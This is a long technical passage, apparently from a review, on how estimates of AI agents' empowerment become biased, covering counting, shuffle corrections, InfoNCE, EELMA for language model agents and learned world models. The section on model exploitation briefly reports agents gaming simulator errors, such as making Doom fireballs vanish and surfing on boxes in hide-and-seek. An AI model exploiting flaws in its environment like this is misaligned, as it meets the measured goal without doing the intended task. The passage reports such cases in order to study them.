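Song and colleagues tested this in their two games. In Gridworld, an agent moves around a small grid with boxes in it, and in Tower of Hanoi it moves disks between three rods. The researchers had a small language model rewrite the description of each state in as varied a way as it could, so that a rod might become a peg, a tower or a post. In Gridworld, the average estimate from counting fell from 0.134 to 0.011 bits, although the agent's play was the same. EELMA's estimate hardly moved, going from 0.149 to 0.155. EELMA converts each description into a list of numbers and learns to give similar lists to descriptions of the same state, which lets it pool observations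 that counting keeps apart. (The neural networks involved can overfit, which is a separate problem.)

The results for Tower of Hanoi contradict each other. In the paper's main table, EELMA's typical error is 0.127 bits per state on the rewritten text, slightly lower than its 0.158 on the original wording. But in an appendix chart, its average estimate falls from 0.223 to 0.025 bits, which is 0.270 bits below the reference value of 0.295. The table reports root-mean-square error, which can't be smaller than the gap between the averages if both cover the same states with the same weights. The two figures might come from different runs or weight the states differently, but the paper doesn't reconcile them. It describes EELMA as robust in both games in the main text, but reports in the appendix that EELMA degrades substantially in Tower of Hanoi. The evidence for robustness is good in Gridworld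 but unreliable in Tower of Hanoi.

Even the lower figure wouldn't necessarily mean that EELMA failed. Song and colleagues point out that performance depends on how faithfully the rewriting preserves the state. If the new description garbles a disk's position, no estimator can recover it.

The reference values are also plug-in estimates, made from the original wording. Four disks on three rods have 81 arrangements, and there are six possible moves between rods. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues advise collecting many more samples than the number of actions times the number of outcomes. For Tower of Hanoi, that would mean many more than 486 observations of each arrangement, or about 39,000 in all, from the 800 games that Song and colleagues recorded. Fewer would be needed in practice, because the agents would seldom have tried some moves or reached some arrangements. The reference value of 0.295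 bits may still be somewhat inflated, in which case EELMA's 0.223 on the original wording was closer to the true value than it appears.

### Corrections and where they fail

The most common correction is to shuffle the data. The analyst randomly reassigns the recorded actions among outcomes that share a starting state, then runs the estimator again. This produces a null reading, the value the estimator returns when actions have no effect. Ideally, subtracting it from the original estimate leaves only real control. On the panel with four useless buttons and 16 messages, the original estimate and the null reading both average 0.18 bits after 200 presses, so the corrected estimate averages zero, the correct value.

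Subtraction can remove real control as well. Suppose each button brings up one of its own four messages at random. Each message then identifies its button, so the true empowerment is 2 bits, and counting gives exactly 2 bits after 50 presses of each. Shuffling produces pairs of buttons and messages that could never occur, which gives a null reading of about 0.18 bits and a "corrected" estimate of 1.82. Panzeri and Treves explain why with a more general formula for the bias:

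[Σ K_a − K − (|A| − 1)] / (2N ln 2)

K_a is the number of outcomes that can follow action a, and K is the number that can occur at all. If all 16 messages can follow every button, the bracket is 64 − 16 − 3 = 45, as before. If each button has its own four messages, the bracket is 16 − 16 − 3 = −3, so there is almost no bias to remove.

Panzeri and Treves therefore recommend estimating how many outcomes are possible after each action and subtracting the bias that the formula gives. In their tests on simulated neurons with 16 stimuli and 16 categories of response, their method needed about 16 trials per stimulus to bring the bias down to a few per cent, compared with about 100 for shuffle subtraction and 256 for the uncorrected estimate.

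Sheintuch and colleagues instead scale the null reading before subtracting it. They assume that the bias in the real data is a fixed fraction of the null reading, whatever the sample size, and find that fraction by comparing the full record with a smaller part of it. If I₁ and I₂ are the estimates from the part and from the whole, and Z₁ and Z₂ are the matching null readings, the corrected value is

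I₂ − Z₂ (I₁ − I₂)/(Z₁ − Z₂)

This works on both panels. With the useless buttons, the estimate shrinks as fast as the null reading as the sample grows, so the fraction is 1 and the corrected value is zero. If each button has its own messages, the estimate is 2 bits whatever the sample size, so the fraction is zero and the corrected value stays at 2 bits. On simulated neurons with known information content, the scaled version reached 90% of the true value with less than 6 minutes of data, while plain subtraction reached only 86% with the full 20 minutes.

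Extrapolation can correct the bias without shuffling. The analyst calculates the estimate from samples of several sizes N, fits a curve of the form a + b/N + c/N², and takes a as the value for unlimited data. On the useless panel, counting gives 0.39 bits on average from 100 presses and 0.18 from 200. A straight line through those two points, plotted against 1/N, reaches −0.03 bits at infinite N. This is close to the true value of zero, and the c/N² term is included to correct the remaining error. *Information Processing Capacity of Stationary Physical Systems* (Ramachandran and Massar, 2026) uses extrapolation to correct a similar 1/N bias in a different kind of capacity, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a physical system can compute a function.

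All these methods fail when each message has its own serial number. The estimate is 2 bits at every sample size, so extrapolation also gives 2 bits, and the flat curve can be mistaken for evidence that there is enough data. Shuffle subtraction gives 2 − 2 = 0, which is right if the buttons are useless, but it also gives zero if the buttons choose the messages, because each shuffled message still has its own number. The scaled version divides zero by zero. Someone has to notice the serial numbers and remove them before estimating anything.

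Maximising an estimate needs its own safeguard. Rudelt, González Marx and colleagues (2021), in *Embedding optimization reveals long-lasting history dependence in neural spiking activity*, wanted to know how well a neuron's past activity predicts whether it will fire now. They divided the past into time bins, marked each bin as more or less active, and looked for the division that gave the highest mutual information. Twenty bins allow more than a million different pasts, so a search using a plug-in estimator would favour the division whose information was most overestimated. Rudelt and colleagues therefore maximise only estimates that pass a test for bias, or that come from an estimator which, to leading order in the sample size, errs on the low side. This keeps the highest value conservative, but it misses some real dependence.

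For empowerment, the equivalent is to choose the best mix of actions using one set of data and estimate empowerment using another. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues do something similar in their test for zero leakage. They repeat the experiment 40 times, find the best mix from the first repetition and use it for all the others. If someone did this with the hundred useless buttons, and one button happened to precede the light in the first round, that button would get half the weight in the second round too. But it would have only a 1% chance of preceding the light again, so the average estimate would drop from 1 bit to about 0.05.

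## Neural estimators and the limits of their guarantees

Counting fails when states rarely repeat, as with text or camera images. Variational estimators instead train a neural network to approximate or bound the mutual information, so that what the network learns from one observation carries over to similar ones. Many are proven to give a lower bound, a value no higher than the true one, but the proof protects against inflation only on fresh data and only for one bound at a time. EELMA, the method for language model agents, subtracts one score from another, and the proof does not cover the difference.

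### Guessing the action from the outcome

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to calculate empowerment from raw pixels, where the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm would have to go through every possible image. They started from the fact that mutual information is symmetric, so the subtraction also works the other way round:

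I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

H(A | s) is the uncertainty about which action the agent will take, and H(A | S′, s) is the uncertainty that remains once the outcome is known. If the agent controls the outcome, an observer can infer the action from it.

H(A | s) is easy to calculate when the researchers themselves set the odds of each action. The other term requires the true probability of each action given the outcome, which nobody knows. Mohamed and Rezende therefore train a network, q, to guess the action from the outcome, using a bound that Barber and Agakov had derived. Anyone who guesses with the wrong probabilities is, on average, more surprised by the answer than someone who uses the right ones. A network's average surprise is therefore at least H(A | S′, s), and subtracting too much makes the result too low:

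I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[ log₂ q(A | S′, s) ]

The two sides are equal when the network's probabilities are exactly right.

On the panel where four buttons each light their own lamp, H(A | s) is 2 bits if the agent presses all four equally often. A network that always assigns the right button a probability of 100% gives a bound of 2 + 0 = 2 bits. At 70%, the bound is 2 + log₂ 0.7 = 1.49 bits. If the four buttons are useless, the network does best by assigning each one 25%, which gives 2 − 2 = 0 bits. If it always assigns 70% to the same button and 10% to each of the others, the bound is −0.62 bits, which is valid but uninformative.

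The formula needs no table of probabilities, because the researchers can let the agent act and average the network's results. To find the maximum in the definition of empowerment, Mohamed and Rezende alternate between improving the guesses and shifting the agent towards actions that the network can identify. They also limit how varied the actions can be, which introduces a constant β into the final formula:

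E(s) = (1/β) log₂ Σ 2^(β u(a))

Here u(a) is the average of log₂ q for action a, and the sum runs over all the actions. With β = 1, this is the original bound at its best mix of actions. A limit on variety corresponds to a β of 1 or more, which can only lower the result. But setting β to ½ would give 2 bits for four useless buttons. Mohamed and Rezende also train another network to approximate E(s) by minimising squared error, and that network's output can be above or below the bound.

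### InfoNCE and its ceiling

Guessing the action outright is awkward when actions are free text. InfoNCE, which dates from 2018, uses a multiple-choice test. Take a batch of K recorded pairs, each with an input x (such as a state and an action) and the outcome y that followed. For each input, a network f scores all K outcomes in the batch, and the scores are good if the true outcome gets a large share of the total. The estimate is the average over the batch of

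log₂ [ e^f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ e^f(xᵢ, yⱼ) ) ]

The estimate is the logarithm of the batch size K times the true outcome's share. With the four-lamp panel and a batch of 256, about 64 outcomes in the batch show the same lamp as the true one. Even a perfect network can't tell these apart, so it assigns the true outcome a share of about 1/64, and the estimate is log₂ (256/64) = 2 bits. If the buttons do nothing, every outcome gets a share of 1/256 and the estimate is zero.

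No share can exceed 1, so the estimate can't exceed log₂ K, where K is the batch size. A batch of 256 limits the estimate to 8 bits, and an estimate of 20 bits would need a batch of more than a million. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2020) tested InfoNCE with batches of 128 on data whose true mutual information was 153 bits. It returned 7.0 bits, the maximum for that batch size.

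### Fresh data and training data

Both bounds hold when the network is fixed before it is tested on fresh samples from the true process. The average result of such tests is no higher than the true value, although a single test can exceed it by chance. The guarantee doesn't cover testing a network on its training data, because the network may have learned coincidences in that sample.

The useless buttons with serial-numbered messages are an extreme case. A large enough network can memorise which button came before each number. If it gives 97% to the remembered button and 1% to each of the others, the Mohamed–Rezende formula gives 1.96 bits on the training data. On new messages, the same network might still give one button 97% but be right only a quarter of the time, which would give −2.99 bits. Since the true value is zero, the bound fails on the training data, though it holds on the new messages.

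Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, tracked this during training. They generated pairs of 500-number lists that shared exactly 4 bits of information through ten hidden variables, then trained estimators on either 256 or 16,384 pairs. The estimate on the training data started too low, rose past 4 bits and kept rising. With InfoNCE, it rose until it reached the estimator's ceiling. The curve had no visible change at the true value, so waiting for it to level off would have given the wrong answer. The estimate on held-out data, which the network had not trained on, rose at first and then fell sharply to below zero.

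Their stopping rule is to find the point in training where the held-out estimate peaks and report the training estimate from that point. If the actions have no effect, the held-out estimate should hardly rise, so the rule should stop training before the network has memorised much. But the reported number still comes from training data, so it is no longer a lower bound. Using the rule to choose the network and then testing that network on a third set of data would restore the guarantee.

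Abdelaleem and colleagues add a check for sample size. They split the data into more and more parts, repeat the estimate on each part, and extrapolate to unlimited data if the results lie close to a straight line. Otherwise they report that estimation has failed. With 256 pairs, this recovered the 4 bits almost exactly. But the method depends on the information passing through a few hidden variables. When the same 4 bits were spread over 500 hidden variables, the InfoNCE estimate remained far too low even with around 100,000 pairs.

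SMILE, another estimator they tested, erred in the opposite direction, greatly overestimating when the true value was 8 bits. More data made this worse because it allowed longer training. SMILE limits the network's scores to a fixed range to stabilise the results, and it isn't a strict lower bound. A version that also penalised overly precise internal representations stayed accurate.

### Why many estimates are too low

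Inflation isn't the usual complaint about these methods. Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *MIST*, write that estimators typically give values that are too low, especially when the true mutual information is high. McAllester and Stratos proved that part of this is unavoidable. Their theorem concerns any method that works out a lower bound from N samples and promises to be right 99% of the time, whatever the data are like. Such a method will, at least 96% of the time, return no more than

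2 ln N + 5 nats, or about 2 log₂ N + 7.2 bits

A nat is the unit of information when using natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits. The limit is 27 bits with 1,000 samples and 47 bits with a million.

The proof relies on the fact that a simpler source could have produced the same samples. Suppose the original source has an enormous number of rare outcomes, and the simpler one replaces them all with a smaller set of equally likely outcomes, numbering some multiple of N². In N draws from either source, hardly any of the rare outcomes will appear twice, so the pattern of repeats looks the same. The simpler source has an entropy of at most roughly the logarithm of N², and mutual information can't exceed entropy. A method that must be right about the simpler source therefore can't return a value above that limit for the original one.

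The theorem doesn't rule out a false reading of half a bit. Effective empowerment in Song and colleagues' text games is below 1 bit, far under the theorem's limit. The theorem also doesn't apply to estimators without a guarantee, and these can return any value.

Foresti, Franzese and colleagues compared seven estimators in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (July 2026) and found that none was best in every case. Older methods based on the distances between neighbouring data points did best in low dimensions. InfoNCE and similar estimators were robust to small samples when the true mutual information was low, but could not reach high values. In tests that varied how strongly the brightness of two handwritten digits was related, the MINE estimator made no error when there was no relation, but was off by 3.3 bits when the true value was 7.2 bits.

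The same methods failed on raw colour photographs but were nearly perfect once another network compressed each photograph to a short list of numbers. This is encouraging for EELMA, which also compresses its text, as long as the compression keeps what matters. On unrelated pairs of compressed photographs, InfoNCE had no measurable error, but one version of MINDE, a newer estimator built on diffusion models (the kind of network behind many image generators), was off by 5.9 bits. So a neural estimator can show several bits of information where there are none.

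Gritsai and colleagues trained a network, MIST, on 625,000 synthetic datasets with known mutual information to predict the value directly instead of using a bound. They show that the ideal network returns the average of all plausible values given the data. For useless actions, whose true value is zero, that average is positive unless the data rule out every positive value, so even the ideal network somewhat overestimates values near zero.

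### EELMA's two scores

EELMA has to separate the effect of the action from everything else that makes a later observation likely. For example, an agent on a shop's checkout page will probably see a payment page soon, whatever it does next. Song and colleagues therefore train networks on two InfoNCE tasks. In one, the networks use the current observation o and the action a to pick the true later observation o* from a batch of 256. In the other, they use only o.

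The networks turn each text into a list of 32 numbers. One network, φ, handles the current observation, with or without the action, and another, ψ, handles the later observation. The score is the product of the two lists, entry by entry, added up. Song and colleagues define the estimate as the average difference between the two scores:

Ê = average of [ φ(o, a)·ψ(o*) − φ(o)·ψ(o*) ]

If training goes perfectly, the scores have these values:

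φ(o, a)·ψ(o*) = log [ P(o* | o, a) / P(o*) ] + C₁(o, a)

φ(o)·ψ(o*) = log [ P(o* | o) / P(o*) ] + C₂(o)

P(o*) is how common the later observation is overall, and it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. That leaves

log [ P(o* | o, a) / P(o* | o) ] + C₁(o, a) − C₂(o)

The average of the logarithm is the effective empowerment. C₁ − C₂ is an error, which Song and colleagues say need not average to zero when the batch is finite or training is imperfect. If the actions do nothing, the logarithm is zero and the whole estimate is C₁ − C₂. An average error of 0.2 bits would then look like 0.2 bits of control, slightly more than their Gridworld agents scored with step-by-step reasoning.

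The leftover terms arise because InfoNCE depends only on each outcome's share of the total for a given input, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the shares unchanged. Scores of 3, 1 and 1 give the same shares as 13, 11 and 11. Training therefore does not directly favor any particular value of C₁ or C₂. Song and colleagues write that both terms vanish at the optimum as the batch grows, but these shifts do not change the value of their formula at any batch size. In practice, the leftover terms may stay small because the two scores share their networks.

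EELMA adapts an estimator from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, where the leftover shift does less harm. There the networks are also trained in reverse, to pick the right starting point for a given outcome. A shift that differed between starting points would cause errors in this reverse task, so ideal training leaves only a constant in each score. The paper notes that the estimate may therefore be off by a fixed amount, but that this doesn't change which behaviour earns the most reward. That makes the estimate good enough for training an assistant, which was the paper's purpose, but not for finding out whether an agent has any control at all.

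### Why subtraction loses the guarantee

A simple way to remove C₁ and C₂ is to subtract the two complete InfoNCE estimates instead of the raw scores. Each estimate depends only on shares, so the shifts drop out. Each would also be a lower bound if tested on fresh data, but subtracting one from the other doesn't give a lower bound on the true difference.

Suppose the observation and action together carry 2.0 bits about what comes later, and the observation alone carries 1.5, so the action adds 0.5 bits. The table shows what happens with different valid lower bounds.

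| True value with action | True value without | Bound with action | Bound without | True difference | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 9.0 | 8.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The estimate is too high whenever the bound without the action falls further short than the bound with it. In the third row, this error makes an agent with no control appear to have half a bit. This could happen if the network loses a detail when it compresses a long web page and the text of the action mentions that detail. The action then improves the prediction by repeating something that was already on the page. In the last row, both bounds have hit the ceiling for a batch of 256, so the estimate shows no control even though the agent has some. EELMA's raw scores have no such ceiling, so its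 estimate has no upper limit either.

McAllester and Stratos had the same difficulty with their own method, which trains one model to predict X and another to predict X from Y, then subtracts the second model's average surprise from the first's. Each average is an upper bound on an entropy, but they point out that the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. The method did far better than InfoNCE on large values, estimating 150 bits when the true value was 153. It gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and −2.4 bits after they shuffled the articles to make the pairs unrelated, which they reasonably describe as close to zero. An error of that size is small next to 120 bits, but it would be large enough to obscure the effective empowerment of a language model agent.

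### Negative estimates

EELMA's negative values have the same source. They occur when the score with the action is, on average, lower than the score without it, as if knowing the action made the actual outcome harder to predict. A negative value can be correct for a single outcome. When the switch that fails 10% of the time does fail, the value is log₂ (0.1/0.5) = −2.32 bits, because the setting pointed to the wrong result. A success has a value of 0.85 bits. The average, weighted by how often each happens, is 0.53 bits, as in the earlier calculation. With the true probabilities, this average can never be negative, whether it covers all actions or just one.

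In the login test, the estimate averaged −0.152 bits for invalid passwords alone. Because the estimate is a difference, it isn't a lower bound, although Song and colleagues describe such values as a lower bound that happens to lie below zero. A negative lower bound would be harmless, but an error of at least 0.152 bits on these actions suggests that estimates for other actions may also be wrong. An equally large positive error on another action would look like an ordinary positive reading.

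Setting negative estimates to zero would make matters worse by raising the average. If the estimates for a set of useless actions are 0.15 bits too high half the time and 0.15 bits too low the other half, they average zero. Replacing the negative estimates with zero raises that average to 0.075 bits.

### Checking EELMA against known values

The main evidence that EELMA works comes from Gridworld and Tower of Hanoi, where Song and colleagues could also estimate effective empowerment by counting. They compared the two methods state by state and found rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. A rank correlation measures how closely two lists agree in order, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relation. EELMA is therefore fairly good at identifying the states in these games where the agent has more control.

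A rank correlation can't detect inflation, however. If five states have true values of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 bits, and an estimator returns 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8, the correlation is 1, although every estimate is at least 1 bit too high. A rank correlation is also no use when actions do nothing in any state, which is the case that matters most for false readings, because all the true values are zero and there is no order to recover.

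The size of the errors is more informative. With the original wording, EELMA's average estimate was about 11% above the counting estimate in Gridworld, with a typical error of 0.056 bits for a single state, and below it in Tower of Hanoi. So EELMA did not grossly inflate empowerment in either game, at least relative to counting. But both methods probably used the same playthroughs, so the same chance coincidences could have affected both estimates.

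Song and colleagues don't describe a held-out set of games for the final estimate. EELMA's estimates settled after about 10,000 training steps of 256 examples each, or 2.56 million examples, drawn from 800 games. Even if each game lasted 50 moves, each move would be used 64 times on average. This may do little harm in Tower of Hanoi, where the same situations keep recurring and provide evidence against any coincidence the network has memorised. Web pages recur much less often, and there are no counts to check those estimates against.

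The design of the networks also affects the result. On the reworded Gridworld text, the typical error was 0.107 bits when the researchers kept the underlying language model fixed and 0.056 bits when they let training adjust it slightly. Larger adjustments made training collapse. The smallest of the three language models they tried had the lowest error, 0.034 bits. Estimates also vary by chance. For one agent on one set of web tasks, three training runs on the same records gave 0.37, 0.43 and 0.47 bits.

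A null reading would test the zero point directly, but Song and colleagues don't report one. Without it, the difference between the estimates for two states or two agents is better supported than the absolute value of either estimate, but that difference is reliable only if C₁ − C₂ is about the same for both.

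## Errors in a learned or simulated world

EELMA works from records of an agent's past actions and their outcomes. A record shows only one action and one outcome for each moment, and nobody can return to that moment in the real world to see what other actions would have done. Many methods therefore estimate empowerment inside a world model, a learned or simulated version of the environment that predicts what follows an action and can be restarted from the same state any number of times.

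Finding the maximum takes many trials. *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2024) describes an earlier method that may have to compare thousands of slightly different sets of skills, each with its own trials from the same starting state. In a model, those trials take only computing time. But the estimate then describes the model, so any difference between the model and the real world can distort the estimate. Running more trials in the model reduces chance coincidences but doesn't correct the model's errors.

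### Noise missing from the model

Suppose an agent sets a dial, and a later reading equals the setting plus random noise. The noise follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with variance σ², and the agent's settings can have a variance of at most P, the signal power. The capacity of this Gaussian channel is

C = ½ log₂(1 + P/σ²)

With a signal power of 1 and a noise variance of 1, the agent has 0.5 bits of control. If a model underestimates the noise variance as 0.01, the formula gives ½ log₂ 101 = 3.3 bits, equivalent to ten settings that an observer could always tell apart. Each further hundredfold cut in the noise variance adds another 3.3 bits. A model that predicts one certain outcome for each setting has no noise, so the formula gives infinity.

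A limited number of outcomes keeps the error finite, but it can still be large. If a lamp comes on 51% of the time after one button and 49% of the time after another, the true capacity is 0.0003 bits. A model that returns only the most likely outcome predicts "on" for the first button and "off" for the second, so its estimated capacity is 1 bit.

A model can also underestimate noise when it predicts several steps ahead. Jung and colleagues learned a one-step model and chained its predictions, using only the average predicted state from each step as the starting point for the next. They point out that this tends to understate the variance, because it ignores the uncertainty in earlier steps. If each of five steps adds independent noise with a variance of 1, the true variance at the end is 5, but the chained prediction includes only the 1 from the last step. With a signal power of 5, the estimated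 empowerment is then 1.3 bits instead of 0.5. Jung and colleagues considered the error negligible in their experiments, which looked only three to five steps ahead.

### When researchers choose the noise

Jung and colleagues simulated a pendulum, a bicycle and a two-part swinging robot using exact equations with no noise. Under these equations, each of the pendulum's 125 action sequences would normally lead to a slightly different state, so its empowerment would be log₂ 125 ≈ 7 bits almost everywhere. The researchers therefore added Gaussian noise. With too little noise, every state scored close to the maximum, and with too much, the effects of different actions blurred together. They found suitable levels by trial and error, using a variance of 0.01 for the pendulum and 0.001 for the bicycle.

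The number of bits therefore depends partly on the researchers' choice, though the ranking of states can still be useful. An agent that always moved towards higher empowerment swung the pendulum up and balanced it, almost as directly as a controller designed for that goal.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, learn the channel from data but don't estimate its noise. They train a network to predict the outcome of an action sequence by minimizing squared error, so it learns the actions' average effect but not the scatter around it. They calculate capacity assuming a fixed noise variance of 1. For a dial with a signal power of 1, this gives 0.5 bits even if the true noise variance is 4 and the true capacity is only 0.16 bits. Their method was the only one of three that consistently balanced a pendulum, which is evidence that it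 ranks states well but doesn't show that its capacity estimates are accurate.

Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, avoid the choice by redefining empowerment. In a continuous world without randomness, classical empowerment is infinite in any state, so it can't distinguish an open field from a narrow passage. Daubt and Redder instead use the logarithm of the volume the agent can reach within a set time. They argue that adding the same small noise everywhere would make the leftover entropy equal in every state, so leaving that term out shifts all the values by the same constant and doesn't affect their ranking.

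The new values are useful for comparing states but don't have a meaningful zero. A reachable area of one square metre scores 0 bits, and the same area measured in square centimetres scores 13.3 bits. In a simulated test with 100 obstacle layouts, a drone with an ordinary navigation reward succeeded 82% of the time. When the reward also depended on the reachable volume, the drone succeeded between 89% and 99% of the time, depending on a safety setting.

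Daubt and Redder say that their implementation extends naturally to random systems because it needs only a simulator. This would bring back the noise problem, because the program estimates the volume from the points where simulated paths end. If a drone can choose any position in a one-metre square, and gusts then push it up to a metre either way along each axis, the end points cover nine square metres. The score rises by 3.2 bits even though the gusts reduce the drone's control.

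### Control that exists only in the model

A model can also predict effects that don't exist. Suppose a panel has 100 buttons that do nothing, and a learned model is right about 98 of them but predicts that one opens a door and another turns off the light. If the agent presses all the buttons equally often, the two mistakes produce only 0.16 bits of false control. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm favors the most distinguishable actions, so it gives a third of the weight to each of those two buttons and a third to the other 98 combined. This raises the false control to log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits.

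When a model underestimates noise, the false effects it predicts look larger. Suppose a model's errors give a useless dial an apparent effect with a variance of 0.01. If the noise has a variance of 1 and the model estimates it correctly, the false capacity is only 0.007 bits. If the model instead puts the noise variance at 0.01, the false capacity is 0.5 bits.

*Model exploitation* is the usual name for what happens when an agent trained in a model learns behaviour that works only there. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that this possibility is almost unavoidable. Apart from trivial cases, any model that doesn't rank all policies (ways of behaving) exactly as reality does will rank some pair in reverse, provided that the agent can vary its behaviour continuously. The paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before a serious reversal becomes possible. Let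 δ be the largest error in the probability of any set of next states, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. The model and reality can't disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε each as long as the effective planning horizon is no longer than

H = ½ [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

With ε = 1 and an error of one percentage point, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires a model with a hundredth of that error.

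The proof shows only that a reversed pair exists. Training may not find it, and a small reversal may be harmless. The proof also assumes that the reward is the same in the model and in reality. An empowerment reward calculated inside a model violates this assumption, because the model's errors affect both where the agent expects to go and how much control it seems to have there.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases of AI systems exploiting errors in learned or simulated worlds. In one, an agent learned to play the shooting game *Doom* inside a learned model of it, and found movements that made approaching fireballs disappear. An empowerment estimate from that model could include up to 1 bit for choosing whether a fireball continued to exist, which the agent couldn't do in the actual game.

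In another case, two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a hand-built simulator. The seekers learned to "surf" on boxes to get over the hiders' walls, which worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that forced the ramps out through the wall. These actions did change the simulated world, so an empowerment estimate that counted them would be correct for the simulator but too high for physical robots.

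Control learned in a model can also carry over to the real environment. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026), an agent trained only in a learned model of a team battle game won 70.2% of the real games it played on one side of the map. The model was wrong in situations that the agent's play led to, so the researchers kept retraining the model on the agent's latest real games.

Researchers can test for transfer directly. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared the reward an agent expects with the reward it gets, and found little difference on a two-part swinging robot like Jung and colleagues'. *WoVR+* (2026) ran two robot controllers on three tasks, 120 times each in the model and 120 times on a real robot, starting from the same camera images. Across the six combinations of controller and task, success rates in the model and on the real robot had a correlation of 0.97. This is good evidence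 that the model ranks controllers correctly but, like the rank correlations for EELMA, it can't rule out inflated values.

A similar test for empowerment would run the best mix of actions according to the model in the real environment and estimate the mutual information from the outcomes. This takes far fewer real trials than searching for the best mix directly in that environment. On the panel with 100 useless buttons, a few presses of the two suspicious ones would expose the error.

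### Language models as simulators

Some researchers now train language model agents in environments that another language model simulates. In *PhGPO* (2026), the agent's tool calls never reach a real service. A language model reads the call, the task and the recent history, then writes a plausible reply. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) does this without access to the real system. (The language model here plays the part of the world, which is different from asking it to score an agent's empowerment.)

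A simulator may accept a request that the real system would reject. *Gecko* (2026) uses a language model to check each call before simulating a reply. With each of the three models tested, the check caught every error in form but only 63% to 71% of errors in meaning.

If a shop's system refuses every refund above a certain amount, an agent that asks for a larger one has no control over whether the money moves. A simulator that grants 30% of these requests at random makes the agent appear to have 0.18 bits of empowerment. The error is worse if the simulator consistently grants requests with one particular wording, because a search for distinguishable actions can find that wording and raise the estimate to a full bit.

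The wording of the simulator's replies can cause a different error. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same action can get a differently worded reply each time. If the replies never repeat, they inflate an estimate made by counting, as the serial numbers did. Turning off the randomness may not help. Suppose four different searches would all return the same "no results" message in a real shop. The simulator might word its reply to each search differently but repeat that wording every time the search is run. The agent would then have 2 bits of control over the simulator's text and none over the shop's.

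*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models simulate software tools. The researchers gave seven leading models 400 tool calls from 167 environments, along with the state before each call and the tool's code. The models had to predict the reply and the new state, and the researchers compared these predictions with the results of running the code.

The models were right at least 99% of the time when the call should have left the state unchanged, but when it should have changed something, they got the whole new state right only 10% to 23% of the time. For four of the models, between 50% and 64% of the wrong states in the harder cases came with an exactly correct reply, so an agent reading the reply would have seen no sign of the error. One wrong field counted as a failure, and some fields held clock times that no model could have predicted. The models also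 answered without extended reasoning, so these figures may understate what language models can do.

These simulators didn't always inflate empowerment. All seven models correctly left the state unchanged after each of the 20 calls that the real tool refused. With more complex calls, many predicted no change when several fields should have changed, which would make an agent seem less powerful than it is. But Liu and colleagues gave the models the code and the correct current state. Without these, a simulator has to infer the rules and work out the state from the conversation, where its earlier mistakes can carry over.

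Training helps to some extent. *From Word to World* (2025) found that language models trained on enough examples from a text environment can track its state over long interactions, but their reliability depends on how well those examples cover the agent's behaviour. Liu and colleagues trained a small model that scored 45.3% overall, slightly above the 42.3% of the best of the seven large models. It still failed almost every time a call changed five or more fields.

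### Ensembles and uncertainty

One defence against effects that exist only in a model is to train several models and see where they disagree. Suppose each of five models wrongly predicts that a different useless button opens a door. Each model alone gives 1 bit. Averaging their predictions before calculating capacity gives each of the five buttons a 20% chance of opening the door, and the capacity falls to 0.11 bits. Averaging can never give a higher capacity than the average of the separate estimates, because capacity is convex. But if all five models learned the same mistake from the same gap in their data, the average is just as wrong as each of them.

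A single model can also represent uncertainty. In *Efficient Empowerment*, Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) propose a model in which neural networks predict the mean and variance of each action's outcome. This allows the noise to be learned instead of chosen, although their pendulum experiment used known equations. The predicted variance is most reliable in states that the training data cover well.

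In unfamiliar states, the method needs a rule for what to do with its own uncertainty. Jung and colleagues wanted their agent to explore, so they raised the score of states it knew little about:

adjusted score = estimate + u (log N − estimate)

Here N is the number of action sequences, and u runs from 0 for the most certain predictions to 1 for the least certain. A completely unfamiliar state therefore gets the maximum score, about 7 bits with 125 sequences, whatever the agent can do there. This is sensible for exploration, but anyone who reads the adjusted score as a measurement of empowerment will credit the agent with the most control in the states it knows least about.

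Some cautious methods can underestimate empowerment instead. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes one, MOReL, that treats uncertain transitions as leading to a state the agent can never leave. Every action has the same result there, so empowerment is zero. This gives the agent no reason to seek out the model's mistakes, but the estimate would also miss any real control the agent has in unfamiliar places.

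### Latent-Predictive Empowerment

Levy and colleagues avoid simulating the full environment. Their method, Latent-Predictive Empowerment (LPE), learns a set of skills, each of which chooses a sequence of actions in advance. One network gives each action sequence a code, a short list of numbers. A second network looks at the state in which the sequence actually ended and predicts the code from that. The score is

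(information that the codes carry about the skills) − (average mismatch between the two networks' codes)

The first term counts how many different things the agent does, whether or not they have different effects. The second term penalizes redundant actions. If two sequences have different codes but end in the same state, that state doesn't identify the code, so the second network has to spread its prediction over both.

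A simplified version with four buttons, each with its own code, shows how the penalty works. All values are in bits.

| What the buttons do | Information in the codes | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lights its own lamp | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Two light one lamp, two light another | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing, or bring up a random picture | 2 | 2 | 0 |
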